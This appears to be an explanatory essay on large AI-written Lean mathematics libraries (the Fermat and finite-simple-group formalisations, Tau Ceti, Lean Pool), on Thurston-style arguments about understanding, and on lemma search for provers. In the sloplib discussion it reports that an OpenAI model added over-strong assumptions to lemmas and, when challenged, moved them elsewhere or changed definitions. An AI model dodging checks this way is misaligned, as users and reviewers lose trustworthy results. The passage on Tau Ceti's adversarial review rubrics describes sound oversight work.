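Huang's matrix has a row and a column for every corner of the n-dimensional cube, with 1 or −1 where two corners share an edge and 0 elsewhere. Fewer than half of the corners are not chosen, so by the interlacing theorem, deleting their rows and columns leaves a matrix that still has an eigenvalue of at least √n. No eigenvalue of this smaller matrix can exceed the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has, so some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours.

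Four agents can work on these statements at the same time without compiling the main theorem or seeing one another's proofs. Each can split its own statement further in the same way. When the last piece is proved, the platform marks the conjecture as proved. Agents can also submit disproofs. In this project, one agent's proof sketch relied on a lemma that a second agent disproved, because the lemma lacked a condition for a boundary case. The first agent posted a corrected version, which completed that part of the proof.

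The Fermat run used the same method with about 30,000 cards. Agents could use the network of statements to see what they could usefully attempt next, and could search the descriptions for results that others had already proved. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. Agents also checked each other's plans. On the fourth day, one agent reviewed another's estimate that a lemma would take days and found that the lemma's proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. The agents also tended to overestimate. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part of the argument, and they finished it that evening.

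Smaller projects now need very little money. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on two consumer subscriptions formalised a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines at a nominal cost of $400. An earlier project used about 30,000 agent runs and an estimated $100,000 to produce 130,000 lines from a combinatorics textbook. Chen and colleagues caution that the two costs aren't comparable, since the $400 is a flat subscription fee and the $100,000 is a metered price. The later project also used better models, so the saving can't all be due to Prove2Me.

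### Axiom's two projects

In October 2026 Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

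Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, producing 43.1 million lines, or nearly 1.8 million a day. The agents started from a blueprint, a map of the proof that Axiom had prepared from the literature. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), lists 100 milestones and 2.05 million declarations.

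Avigad and colleagues had objected that a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem confirms something nobody doubted. The classification is a better case for checking by machine, because few people could know such a scattered proof in full. Most of the problems were small, such as typing errors and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the Lean version proves by a different route. Axiom plans to publish the list of errors, which group theorists can use without reading any Lean. Checking the proof does not settle whether the formal statement is the right one.

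The Fermat code and the classification each aim at a single theorem, but Axiom's next release, in November, was meant as a library. It is a Lean translation of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry that runs to about 7,500 pages. Johan de Jong started the project in 2005, and hundreds of mathematicians have since extended it. Axiom's agents translated all of it into about 16 million lines of Lean, or more than 2,000 lines per page, and linked every declaration to the permanent tag that marks the corresponding passage.

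The choice of the Stacks Project probably helped a great deal, because every theorem in it has a proof, every assumption is explicit, and each step cites the results it uses. De Jong and the other contributors had therefore already decided what to define, in what order and how generally. Axiom's release is good evidence that AI agents can fill in a structure that people designed, but weaker evidence about whether they could design one.

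### Lines per theorem

The table compares these projects with Mathlib as it stood in October 2026. The Fermat row uses Buzzard's line count and Anthropic's count of theorems.

| Code | Lines | Size relative to Mathlib | Items counted | Lines per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | 1 | nearly 300,000 theorems | about 8 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | 5.4 | 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 local lemmas | about 24 |
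| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 17 | 2.05 million declarations | 21 |
| Stacks Project | about 16 million | 6.4 | | |

Together the three AI-written projects are about 29 times the size of Mathlib, and the companies published them within two months.

The Fermat code has 29,511 main theorems, each with an average of 18 local lemmas that no other file can use. If these lemmas count as theorems, as they would in Mathlib, the code has about 24 lines per result, or 19 without the boilerplate that software generated. That is two or three times Mathlib's figure, but harder theorems also need longer proofs. Counting only the main theorems gives about 450 lines each, more than 50 times Mathlib's figure, but that comparison is unfair because it leaves out the lemmas.

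A low number of lines per lemma doesn't rule out waste, since a library can contain the same lemma many times in slightly different forms. Joseph Myers raised this in the community's chat, replying to Buzzard's guess that AI-written proofs would be ten times too long. If there are also ten times too many lemmas, the code is a hundred times too long, and each further level of duplication multiplies the length again. Measuring this waste would require writing the same proof well and comparing the two.

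### From "sloplib" to Tau Ceti

Buzzard's guess came from a February 2026 discussion about an imaginary library called "sloplib", a copy of Mathlib that AI systems would maintain and could extend with long, ugly proofs. Buzzard wasn't proposing to build it. Buzzard wrote that many people thought it was a bad idea, but that it was hard to find a coherent argument against it.

Other members of the community supplied several:

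- Anne Baanen expected the huge files to need a lot of powerful machines for compilation.
- Anatole Dedecker doubted that AI could prove much without Mathlib's carefully designed lemmas, and expected it to get into trouble when it had to rely on its own.
- Shreyas Srinivas had asked an OpenAI model to formalise a well-known theorem about distributed computing. The model added far too strong assumptions to important lemmas, and when Srinivas objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions.
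- Bryan Wang thought that AI companies wouldn't cooperate as Mathlib's contributors do, and that each would end up with its own private copy.

The Fermat proof has since supported some of these objections and weakened others. Baanen was right about compilation. Dedecker's doubt looks weaker, because the agents built many layers of their own definitions and lemmas on top of Mathlib, and Buzzard now considers such code robust enough to use as a foundation. Wang's prediction was half right, since Anthropic and Axiom both published their code but in separate repositories, even though both projects include a good deal of algebraic geometry.

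During the discussion, Kim Morrison linked to "merely true", a library without human review that Morrison and Commelin had planned in late 2025 but never launched. They hoped it would provide shared training data and perhaps be a source for human mathematics. Under its rules, which thequantummilkman quotes in full, contributors could rewrite or delete anything, and anyone who took part in an edit war would face suspensions of exponentially increasing length. Robin Carlier suggested a different experiment, in which only AI systems would review contributions to sloplib.

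Tau Ceti, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative launched in the summer of 2026, combines features of both. AI systems write and review all the code, but people decide what the library should contain and what the reviewers should look for.

### How Tau Ceti works

People begin by writing a roadmap, a mostly plain-text plan for formalising an area such as universal covers, reductive algebraic groups or partial differential equations. Other people then review it. Tau Ceti's organisers expect this design work to require deep expertise in every subject, and they are still learning which kinds of roadmap lead to the best code.

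A contributor then runs a program that gives an AI agent one task at a time. The program puts repairs and reviews ahead of new mathematics and skips any part of a roadmap that someone else has claimed. The agent reads the roadmap, writes the Lean code and opens a pull request, which may add at most 3,000 lines. Under that limit, Anthropic's Fermat code would have needed about 4,500 pull requests.

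After the automatic checks, other AI systems review the pull request against rubrics that people wrote. These cover much of what Mathlib's reviewers look for, including generality, naming, proof quality and whether the library already has the result. The verdict is "block", "changes requested" or "approval". The rubrics include instructions to be adversarial and to look for misformalisations, statements that hold only because nothing satisfies their hypotheses, and "pushing around the lump in the carpet". The last phrase refers to repeatedly moving a difficulty instead of resolving it, which Srinivas saw the model do. People can report problems with the code but leave the repairs to AI.

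Similar models write and review the code, so they may overlook the same mistakes. The organisers have prototype systems in which people and AI systems compare reviews to measure which models and rubrics work best. As of late 2026, the organisers had switched off automatic reviews. Contributors can instead run reviews with their own AI subscriptions, and the software ignores their personal settings so that the results are reproducible.

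Tau Ceti always follows Mathlib's design decisions. It builds on the latest version of Mathlib rather than a monthly release, and a program checks every hour for a newer version. If the new version breaks something in Tau Ceti, agents repair it before the update is applied. Tau Ceti therefore has to adapt when Mathlib's contributors improve a definition, no matter how many of Tau Ceti's theorems depend on the old one.

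Tau Ceti's organisers won't submit its code to Mathlib, so Mathlib's reviewers won't face a large number of pull requests from it. Mathlib's contributors may take any of the code, rework it and submit it themselves.

The organisers also limit Tau Ceti to foundational mathematics, roughly what graduate students at a specialist conference would know about, and leave results from the last few years to others. If a student registers a project that overlaps with a roadmap, the organisers will try to make room for it, even deleting code if necessary. But a student can't reserve a subject as broad as differential geometry.

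Contributors pay for the AI systems that write their code. The organisers currently have almost no budget for reviews and hope that the largest contributors will eventually pay for everyone's reviews. They recognise that this makes research harder for mathematicians who can't afford AI subscriptions, and say they don't know what to do about it.

### Lean Pool and other archives

Tau Ceti is a single library with one set of definitions, whereas Lean Pool collects finished projects that are mostly unrelated. Vasily Ilin and Justin Asher started Lean Pool at a University of Washington hackathon. AI agents search for formalisations published under a suitable licence, update them to the current versions of Lean and Mathlib, and add them to the collection. Contributors can also submit their own projects. When Ilin described the archive in September 2026, people had written 70 of its 211 projects,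 AI systems had written 102, and the other 39 were mixed.

In late November, Lean Pool's front page, *lean-pool*, listed 406 projects and 14.9 million lines, up from 3.2 million lines in September. Unless the older projects changed a lot, the new ones average about 60,000 lines each, four times the earlier average.

The archive's main service is upkeep, which means repairing old code when a new version of Lean or Mathlib breaks it. In Ilin's records, one update broke 100 of 143 projects, while another broke only 3 of 148. AI agents made most of the repairs, but the September update, which broke 97 of 191 projects, needed further work after their first attempt. Under the rules of merely true, those 97 projects would have lost every broken file until somebody restored it.

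Agents also try to make the code shorter and faster to compile, with modest results. One change removed about 55,000 lines and cut the archive's compile time by 6%. Another removed 12,500 lines but made compilation 5% slower.

The cost of AI review depends on how thorough it is. The archive's first 285 priced reviews cost about $309 in total, with a median of 20 cents. A later, more thorough service produced six reviews at a median price of about $89, and Lean Pool then paused the service. At $89 a review, reviewing each of the 4,500 pull requests in the Fermat example once would cost about $400,000.

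AINTLIB, a library for number theory, falls between these two approaches. It keeps separate projects side by side but compiles them together, so that each project can use results from any other. Its standards are deliberately low, so contributors may leave gaps in proofs, and Claude agents continually tidy and generalise the library's contents.

### Whether machines need tidy code

Supporters of these libraries answer the charge that nobody will want to use so much code by pointing to AI agents. A mathematician reads a proof to understand why a theorem is true, but an agent that is only citing the theorem needs to find it, trust its statement and apply it. For that purpose, a 500-line proof is as good as a five-line one once Lean has compiled it. Tau Ceti therefore aims only to be "correct, formal, and reusable", and leaves clarity and understanding to human-curated libraries such as Mathlib.

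On this view, a rough version also doesn't hinder a better one, because curators can start from code that already works, adopt the parts they like and ignore the rest. Chris Birkbeck was less sure when the community discussed sloplib, because people might not bother to write a good version of something that already existed in a bad one, and might get little credit if they did. Tau Ceti's organisers can only ask people not to see its code as an obstacle, though Buzzard didn't see Anthropic's code as one.

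The reply is convincing for proofs but less so for everything else. Matthew Ballard pointed out in the same discussion that long proofs burden AI systems too, because a model can take in only so much text at once and Lean takes longer to run. Definitions matter even more, because an agent can ignore how a lemma was proved but has to work with an awkward definition in the statement of every theorem about the concept. This is a good reason for Tau Ceti to have reviewers check definitions and generality, and to follow Mathlib's decisions.

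The two camps also disagree less than it seems. Morrison and Commelin planned "merely true", yet both signed the warning by Avigad and colleagues about careless formalisation. The warning's criticism of unused code applies most clearly to the Fermat proof, which has many special cases and local lemmas, and least to Tau Ceti. There are early signs that people want to use Tau Ceti. In mid-November 2026, the *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, listed nine packages that depend on Tau Ceti, although one was its own roadmap and two were versions of the same project.

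## The case that most mathematical knowledge lies outside formal libraries

Mathlib's curators and the builders of AI-written libraries disagree about who should write Lean code, but both want to put mathematics into a library. Other mathematicians think a library of checked proofs can hold only part of what they know, and perhaps not the most important part. Their best-known text, *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), predates Lean. The geometer William Thurston wrote it in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had proposed dividing mathematical work into recognised roles of speculation and proof.

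### Thurston's argument

Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought it a mistake to start by asking how they prove theorems, because that question assumes that progress consists of proving them. One of his examples is the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a massive computer calculation. Thurston believed their proof caused controversy because people wanted one they could understand, and that doubts about the theorem had little to do with it.

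In what Thurston calls the definition-theorem-proof model, mathematicians start from axioms, state questions as formal propositions and look for deductions that settle them. This also fairly describes a Lean file. Thurston objects that the model doesn't explain where the questions come from or how people think about them. For example, people can think of a derivative as a ratio of infinitesimal changes, a set of rules for manipulating symbols, the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best linear approximation to a function, or what the function looks like under a microscope of increasing power. Thurston says these are ways of thinking rather than rival definitions, and that the differences "start to evaporate" when someone turns them into formal definitions.

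Mathlib contains only some of these ways of understanding the derivative. Its official definition is closest to the linear approximation, and it includes the symbolic rules and the description as a limit of slopes as lemmas. It leaves out the descriptions in terms of speed and a microscope, because they are aids to thought and no proof needs to cite them.

Thurston also writes that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, with gestures and drawings. A talk on the same proof takes an hour, and a paper runs 15 or 20 pages and takes hours or days to read, because the author translates ideas into symbols and the reader has to translate them back. Some of what specialists know has no written source, though they can supply a proof when asked. Thurston put this more strongly in a 2010 comment quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019): "Mathematics only exists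 in a living community of mathematicians."

Two episodes from Thurston's own career support the argument. As a young man he quickly proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and published them in a conventional, formidable style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the subject, and students heard that Thurston was "cleaning it out". When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on teaching people how he thought, and the field flourished. He sent notes to about 1,200 people, explained the background at workshops and was slow to publish proofs.

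These are two episodes from one career, and Thurston was also defending himself, since Jaffe and Quinn had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example of speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget this context. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn complained that Thurston had steered the discussion away from the goal of putting proofs in the written record. One of Thurston's examples also supports their side. He noted that experts believed Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The details then turned out to have a gap, and Wiles needed about a year and Richard Taylor's help to get around it.

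Thurston called the effort to formalise mathematics by computer "very worthwhile" and expected it to become part of mathematicians' normal working environment. He also foresaw the main difficulty, getting people to agree on compatible definitions, and imagined "international standards commissions" settling the disputes. Mathlib's reviewers now do much of this work. Thurston judged that formal proofs were "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" in 1994, but they are no longer out of reach.

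### What Mathlib leaves out

Mathlib contains definitions, statements and complete proofs, with short comments. It leaves out most of the thinking that led to them, which Lean couldn't check anyway. *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics* (Dong, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a guest post on Buzzard's blog, gives a simple example. If X and Y are independent random variables, then the variance of X + Y is the sum of their variances. This is easy to prove, and the formal proof doesn't need geometry, but a picture of Pythagoras' theorem guides people in using the result. They imagine the variables as arrows at right angles, with the standard deviations as lengths. If these are 3 and 4, the standard deviation of the sum is 5.

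Dong and colleagues add that nobody publishes their first idea for an argument along with where it failed and how they repaired it. Journals leave this out just as formal libraries do, which is one reason people learn so much from talking to mathematicians.

Mathlib can hold an open conjecture as a definition, but the definition doesn't include the reasons for believing the conjecture. For example, `RiemannHypothesis` states the Riemann hypothesis exactly, but it leaves out the evidence that led number theorists to believe it without a proof, such as the trillions of cases that computers have checked.

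Mathlib also contains definitions without most of the reasons for choosing them. In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (2025), the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh admits to not really knowing the axioms for a group. When a course requires them, Venkatesh thinks of examples and counterexamples and writes down properties until they separate the two. For contrast, Venkatesh presents a definition that William McCune justified with a theorem-proving program. It needs only one equation:

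```
x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u
```

The equation is easy to check in any group, because x, y and z all cancel. The program needed about thirty lines to prove the converse, that any operations satisfying the equation form a group, and a person can hardly see how one line leads to the next. Mathlib could define groups by this equation and contain the same theorems about them, but mathematicians don't think of groups this way.

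Venkatesh quotes the mathematician Edward Huntington, who observed in 1937 that axioms don't explain why anyone names one combination of symbols rather than another. Bengio and Malkin's compression measure partly explains this, because a named concept may shorten many proofs, but it doesn't supply the examples that Venkatesh uses to think.

Similarly, a formal proof needn't explain why anyone would try a particular step. One of the 2024 Olympiad problems AlphaProof solved was to find all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large n. AlphaProof considered remainders on division by ab + 1. For some large n, ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, so it must do so for every large n. For some other large n, aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1, so ab + 1 must divide a + 1 and b + 1, which is possible only if a = b = 1. Venkatesh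 took a longer route, working with one prime at a time, and found that the primes dividing ab + 1 cause trouble. This explains why someone would consider ab + 1, but the proof doesn't need that explanation.

The mathematician David Bessis thinks that finding the right concepts can be the hardest part of research. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes a theorem that was easy to prove once the definitions were in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a language to state it in. Bessis never submitted the paper, but a 700-page book later used the language. This example only partly supports the case that knowledge lies outside libraries, because a library can store definitions. His favourite theorem is a clearer example of what libraries miss, since it exists only as an informal remark on a conference slide.

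The number theorist Michael Harris questions whether there is a single proof to formalise. His Quanta Magazine article *Why the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Doesn't Need to Be Enhanced* (2019) describes ten mathematicians who met in Princeton in 2016 to extend Wiles's methods. Harris says that if they were asked to write out Wiles's proof as a sequence of deductions, they would produce ten different versions, and each would call their own version Wiles's proof. He thinks they would all be right, and on that view Anthropic's Lean code is one more version of the proof.

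Harris (2021) holds in *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* that the goal of mathematics is to convert rigorous proofs into heuristics, which people then use to find new proofs. On this view, a formal proof that nobody reads completes only part of the work. Not every mathematician shares these values, and in Silicon Reckoner's *Replies to my fan mail* Harris conceded to critics from the Lean community that he had no right to speak for all mathematicians.

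The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much a complete proof can leave for readers to work out. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026, with a four-page announcement and 175,187 Lean files written with Claude. Two independent kernels accepted it the same day. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated map that readers made to explain how the argument fits together. For another map, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a classifier predicted each file's area of mathematics, but its predictions matched a language model's reading only about half the time. The formal code also helped, because it shows exactly which files depend on which.

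### Prose as the source, Lean as the checker

One can argue similarly that frontier models learn mathematics mainly from textbooks, papers and other prose, and often reason in prose too. On this view, Lean is mostly used to check their results, and Mathlib serves more to support that checking than as a source of knowledge.

*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) presents new Lean code for an argument from a 2007 monograph by John Morgan and Gang Tian. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean version. They formalised every step of the paper's own argument but only a few of the results it cites. Where a formal deduction needed another cited comparison, they took it as a hypothesis. By Xena's figures, more than half of the 722 papers that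 OpenAI released in October 2026 had no Lean code.

Models may also need prose to learn which mathematics is interesting. *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, a Fields Institute talk abstract, proposes that a program unable to tell interesting statements from boring ones will be extremely limited in what it can prove. People mostly convey their sense of what matters in papers and conversation.

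Models may still learn something from Mathlib despite these examples, since its code is also in their training data and AlphaProof searched for its proofs in Lean. If the claim is right, a gap in Mathlib should make a new proof harder to check but not much harder to find.

### What formalising brings into the open

Supporters of formalisation reply that it forces people to make tacit steps explicit, and that they often learn something by doing so. Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the formal turn*, gives an example involving the four-colour theorem, which Thurston had used. While formalising the theorem, Georges Gonthier found it useful to describe maps with a structure called a hypermap. Hales then used hypermaps to reformulate parts of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, and methods from that formalisation helped him prove other long-standing conjectures.

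The best-known case is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In December 2020 Peter Scholze challenged people to formalise a difficult theorem from his work with Dustin Clausen, because he was unsure of part of the proof. Six months later, a group using Lean had verified that part. During this work, Commelin found an explicit replacement for an abstract construction, which made an entire theory unnecessary. Scholze wrote that he had also learned "what actually makes the proof work", namely that it turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about integers.

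This is strong evidence that formalising can produce understanding as well as certainty. But Avigad concedes that spending enough time on any piece of mathematics might do the same. Scholze also explained the insight in a blog post, so it reached other people through prose. When AI agents do the formalising, perhaps nobody spends that time on the proof. Avigad later warned, in an October 2026 essay, that AI could separate getting results from understanding them, according to *Reseña de «The future of mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026).

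*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) defends formalisation as a way to illuminate an argument, with code that people and machines can read equally well, and urges people to make Lean their own. This view is close to the curators' test of whether mathematicians can use the result. Mathlib also has something like Thurston's living community. In 2023 its chat had almost 7,000 subscribers, and newcomers often got answers within seconds.

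### Blueprints and docstrings

People can also attach explanations to formal code. The simplest way is a docstring, a short description in ordinary language placed above a declaration, as in this example from Lean's home page:

```
/-- The factorial is always positive -/
theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < n ! := by
```

This docstring helps a reader who doesn't know the notation, but it only repeats the statement. A longer one could give the motivation or warn about a common mistake, but Lean wouldn't check any of it.

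In Massot's blueprint system, contributors write an informal outline that explains a whole proof, and each definition and theorem in it links to its formal version. A graph shows how these depend on one another, with boxes for definitions and circles for theorems. A blue border means that a statement is ready to be formalised, and a green border means that it has been. The background colour gives the same information about the proof. A newcomer can therefore find a manageable task and see what it contributes to the whole.

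Contributors used blueprints for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and each project in AINTLIB has its own blueprint. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites LeanArchitect, a tool that automates writing blueprints. The tags in Axiom's version of the Stacks Project link the code to the original text. How much a reader learns from such links depends on the prose they lead to. An outline that only lists lemmas in order shows how a proof fits together but not why anyone expected it to work.

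Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises the views of 32 participants at an October 2026 meeting of mathematicians, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice. It also calls for connected, curated repositories and for publication formats that accommodate exposition and interactive work.

### The Weil conjectures in layers

Dong and colleagues have built a prototype of such a format using the Weil conjectures, which André Weil proposed in 1949 and Pierre Deligne finished proving in the 1970s. The conjectures concern how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems, such as the remainders after division by a prime.

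The prototype includes a website that presents the proof at several levels of detail. The top level gives the analogies and the overall strategy. Topologists study shapes with a tool called cohomology, and a version with the right properties, called a Weil cohomology theory, would prove the conjectures. ℓ-adic cohomology is one such theory. A lower level explains how its key properties follow from a particular calculation and some general rules. Further levels add detail until someone can check the whole argument. Readers can start at the top and follow any step down, meeting the technical obstacles where they arise.

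Dong and colleagues believe that AI makes this practical, because language models can fill in tedious details and a proof assistant can check them. Authors would then have more time for the story. *Review of «Towards a world mathematical commons»* (Alonso, 2026) summarises Kunal Marwaha's similar but much larger proposal to formalise mathematics with language models and then arrange the result into parts that people can follow.

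The prototype is a good answer to the complaint that formal proofs lack motivation, since it puts the motivation beside the proof. But Lean can't check the upper levels, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that slogans and analogies are easy to get wrong. Their own summary is an example, because a Weil cohomology theory is enough for most of the Weil conjectures, but Deligne needed further ideas for the hardest one, an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis.

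Thurston's stronger claim is that mathematics exists only in a community of people who understand it. No website can meet that standard, but neither can textbooks or journals, so the claim is a reason to keep teaching and talking rather than a reason to avoid formal libraries. A more practical limitation is that somebody must first work out how to explain a new proof like Alpöge's, whereas Dong and colleagues could draw on decades of explanations of the Weil conjectures.

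## Does Mathlib's coverage limit what AI can prove?

AI systems can only build on Mathlib if it covers enough mathematics to start from. A missing definition is a bigger problem than a missing lemma. A person or AI system can prove the lemma, and Lean will check the proof. But nobody can state a theorem that depends on a missing definition until someone writes that definition, and Lean can't check whether it matches the intended concept.

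### Stating the Hodge conjecture

The Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem that was still open in late November 2026, concerns shapes given by polynomial equations over the complex numbers. Topologists describe such a shape by its cohomology classes, which record its holes in various dimensions. The cycle class map assigns one of these classes to each smaller shape inside it that is also given by polynomial equations. The conjecture is that every class that passes a certain test from analysis is a combination, with rational coefficients, of classes that come from these smaller shapes.

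In November 2026 Mathlib had no cycle class map. Someone had submitted a Lean statement of the conjecture to Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, and Xena reports that the statement relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. By contrast, Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone could start on a formal proof right away.

At the nominal rate of the Prove2Me textbook project, AI systems could write 10,000 lines for less than $30. The larger burden is that people have to read the definitions before they can trust the statement. For the classification of finite simple groups, Xena puts the definitions that matter at about 5,600 lines, spread through more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti.

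Some gaps are outside Mathlib's scope, so they will remain however fast it grows. In February 2026, Barrett and colleagues called the base of computer science in Lean "quite limited". Their example is labelled transition systems, which describe how a program moves from one state to another and don't naturally belong in Mathlib. Many of the standard models of computation had never been formalised.

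### Mathlib and the research literature

Kurgan and colleagues compared formal libraries with the research literature in their TheoremGraph project. They collected 11.7 million theorems, lemmas and similar statements from mathematics preprints, and 388,105 declarations from 25 Lean projects. Mathlib supplied about 90% of the declarations, so it accounted for most of what Lean's libraries covered before the companies released their very large AI-written libraries.

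The ratio of informal to formal statements, 30 to 1, is a poor measure of coverage because papers repeat one another's results and much of Mathlib consists of small lemmas that no paper would state. The researchers instead looked for pairs of formal and informal statements that express the same result. A language model summarised every statement in ordinary language, and a search program matched each Mathlib declaration to the informal statement with the most similar summary. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the closest 100,000 or so pairs and accepted 47,952, including cases where one statement generalised the other. An expert who graded ten of its verdicts agreed with eight.

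About 12% of the declarations therefore have a confirmed counterpart in the preprints. The search found no candidate for 45%. The matches cover at most 0.4% of the informal statements. The true overlap is larger, because the program kept only one informal statement per declaration even if several papers contained the same result.

The small overlap suggests that Mathlib mostly contains groundwork that mathematicians take for granted in research papers, and few of the papers' new results. The overlap doesn't show how much this matters to AI. That depends mainly on whether Mathlib has the earlier results a new proof needs, and there may be only a handful of those.

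### How a prover finds a lemma

A lemma is of little use to a prover that can't find it. Premise selection is the task of finding the theorems in a library that are useful for a given proof. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system. Before any search, a language model writes a description of every declaration in Mathlib, starting with the most basic so that later descriptions can draw on earlier ones. An embedding model then converts each description and its formal statement into a single vector, or list of numbers, so that similar statements have vectors close together.

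When a prover needs help, the embedding model turns its query into a vector q as well. The system compares q with the vector d of each declaration by computing the cosine of the angle between them:

```
similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)
```

This is fast but crude, so a slower model reads the query alongside each of the 50 best candidates, estimates the probability that the candidate is relevant, and reorders the list. The top results go into the prover's prompt.

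Similarity is sometimes a bad guide. Gao and colleagues give the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) can't be factored into polynomials with integer coefficients when p is prime. The classical proof substitutes x + 1 for x and applies a test called Eisenstein's criterion. In Mathlib it is quicker to combine three lemmas from distant files:

```
geom_sum_mul                        (1 + x + … + xⁿ⁻¹)(x − 1) = xⁿ − 1
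Polynomial.cyclotomic_prime         1 + x + … + xᵖ⁻¹ is the p-th cyclotomic polynomial
Polynomial.cyclotomic.irreducible   cyclotomic polynomials can't be factored
```

Cyclotomic polynomials don't appear in the problem, so a search for similar statements may miss the last two lemmas. LeanSearch v2 has a second mode in which a language model sketches a proof, then searches for each step and revises the sketch if Mathlib doesn't support it.

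*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also uses Mathlib's dependency graph. Its program starts from the declarations that match the query and follows links to whatever those depend on, using a version of PageRank that keeps returning to the starting points. The paper tests the program on 69 research-level theorems from merged pull requests. The first 50 results included everything needed for at least one known proof in only 44% of cases, compared with 41% for LeanSearch v2.

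Search programs are worst at finding rare lemmas, which a prover is also least likely to remember. *DAPS* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested its own search program on Mathlib files kept out of the program's training. The program put the most commonly used lemmas among its first 32 results 92% of the time, but only 50% of the time for lemmas that only one test theorem used.

### Experiments with and without search

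Two older projects established how to run such tests. *LeanDojo* (2023) extracted 98,734 theorems from Mathlib and used them to train ReProver, a prover that looks up lemmas as it works. One of its test sets contains only theorems whose proofs need a lemma that no training proof used. *miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024) took 762 theorems from six sources, including recent additions to Mathlib and a separate project on the prime number theorem, so that models were unlikely to have been trained on them. Models given the code that precedes each theorem did far better than models given only the current state of the proof.

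More recent experiments test the same prover with and without a search program. The table gives a range where the researchers tried several search programs or settings. The competition figures are percentages, and the others are numbers of problems solved.

| Problems | Prover | Without search | With search | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in graduate algebra | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 rounds | 4 | 7–20 | Gao and colleagues |
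| 50 research-level theorems | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 rounds | 2 | 3–7 | Gao and colleagues |
| 100 in graduate algebra | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32 rounds | 47 | 70–75 | Xu and colleagues |
| 50 research-level theorems | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32 rounds | 23 | 39–41 | Xu and colleagues |
| 60 at Olympiad level | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32 rounds | 24 | 27–31 | Xu and colleagues |
| 244 from school competitions | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, 4 attempts | 49.9% | 48.9–54.0% | Chen and colleagues |

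Search helped a lot in graduate algebra and on research-level theorems, but much less on competition problems. This makes sense if competition problems need ingenuity and a few familiar lemmas, while advanced algebra depends on theory that Mathlib already contains. In the last row, one search program made the prover perform slightly worse, so giving a prover poorly chosen lemmas can be worse than giving it none.

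The two experiments in graduate algebra used the same 100 problems, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much a better model helps, although the provers' set-ups weren't identical. After eight rounds without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 35 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 4. That difference is larger than the number of problems search had added to Claude's total. Search still helped Gemini, adding 14 to 21 problems to its total at that stage.

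Other researchers found smaller effects or none. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a prover in stages and tested it on 100 Putnam problems with Claude Opus 4.5. Feedback from Lean helped most, followed by a memory of earlier attempts. Searching Mathlib and the web helped least, even though wrong or misused Mathlib theorems and tactics were the largest source of errors. In *VERITAS* (2026), removing search changed the number of theorems proved by at most two out of roughly 200, with either Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. *WybeCoder* (2026), a paper on proving programs correct, reports that library search used more computing without raising the success rate.

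Kurgan and colleagues tested a different task, writing the formal statement of a theorem from a description in words. They used 24 theorems that were new in one version of Mathlib. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 5 right without search results and 8 with results from only the previous version. With so few theorems, the difference could easily be due to chance.

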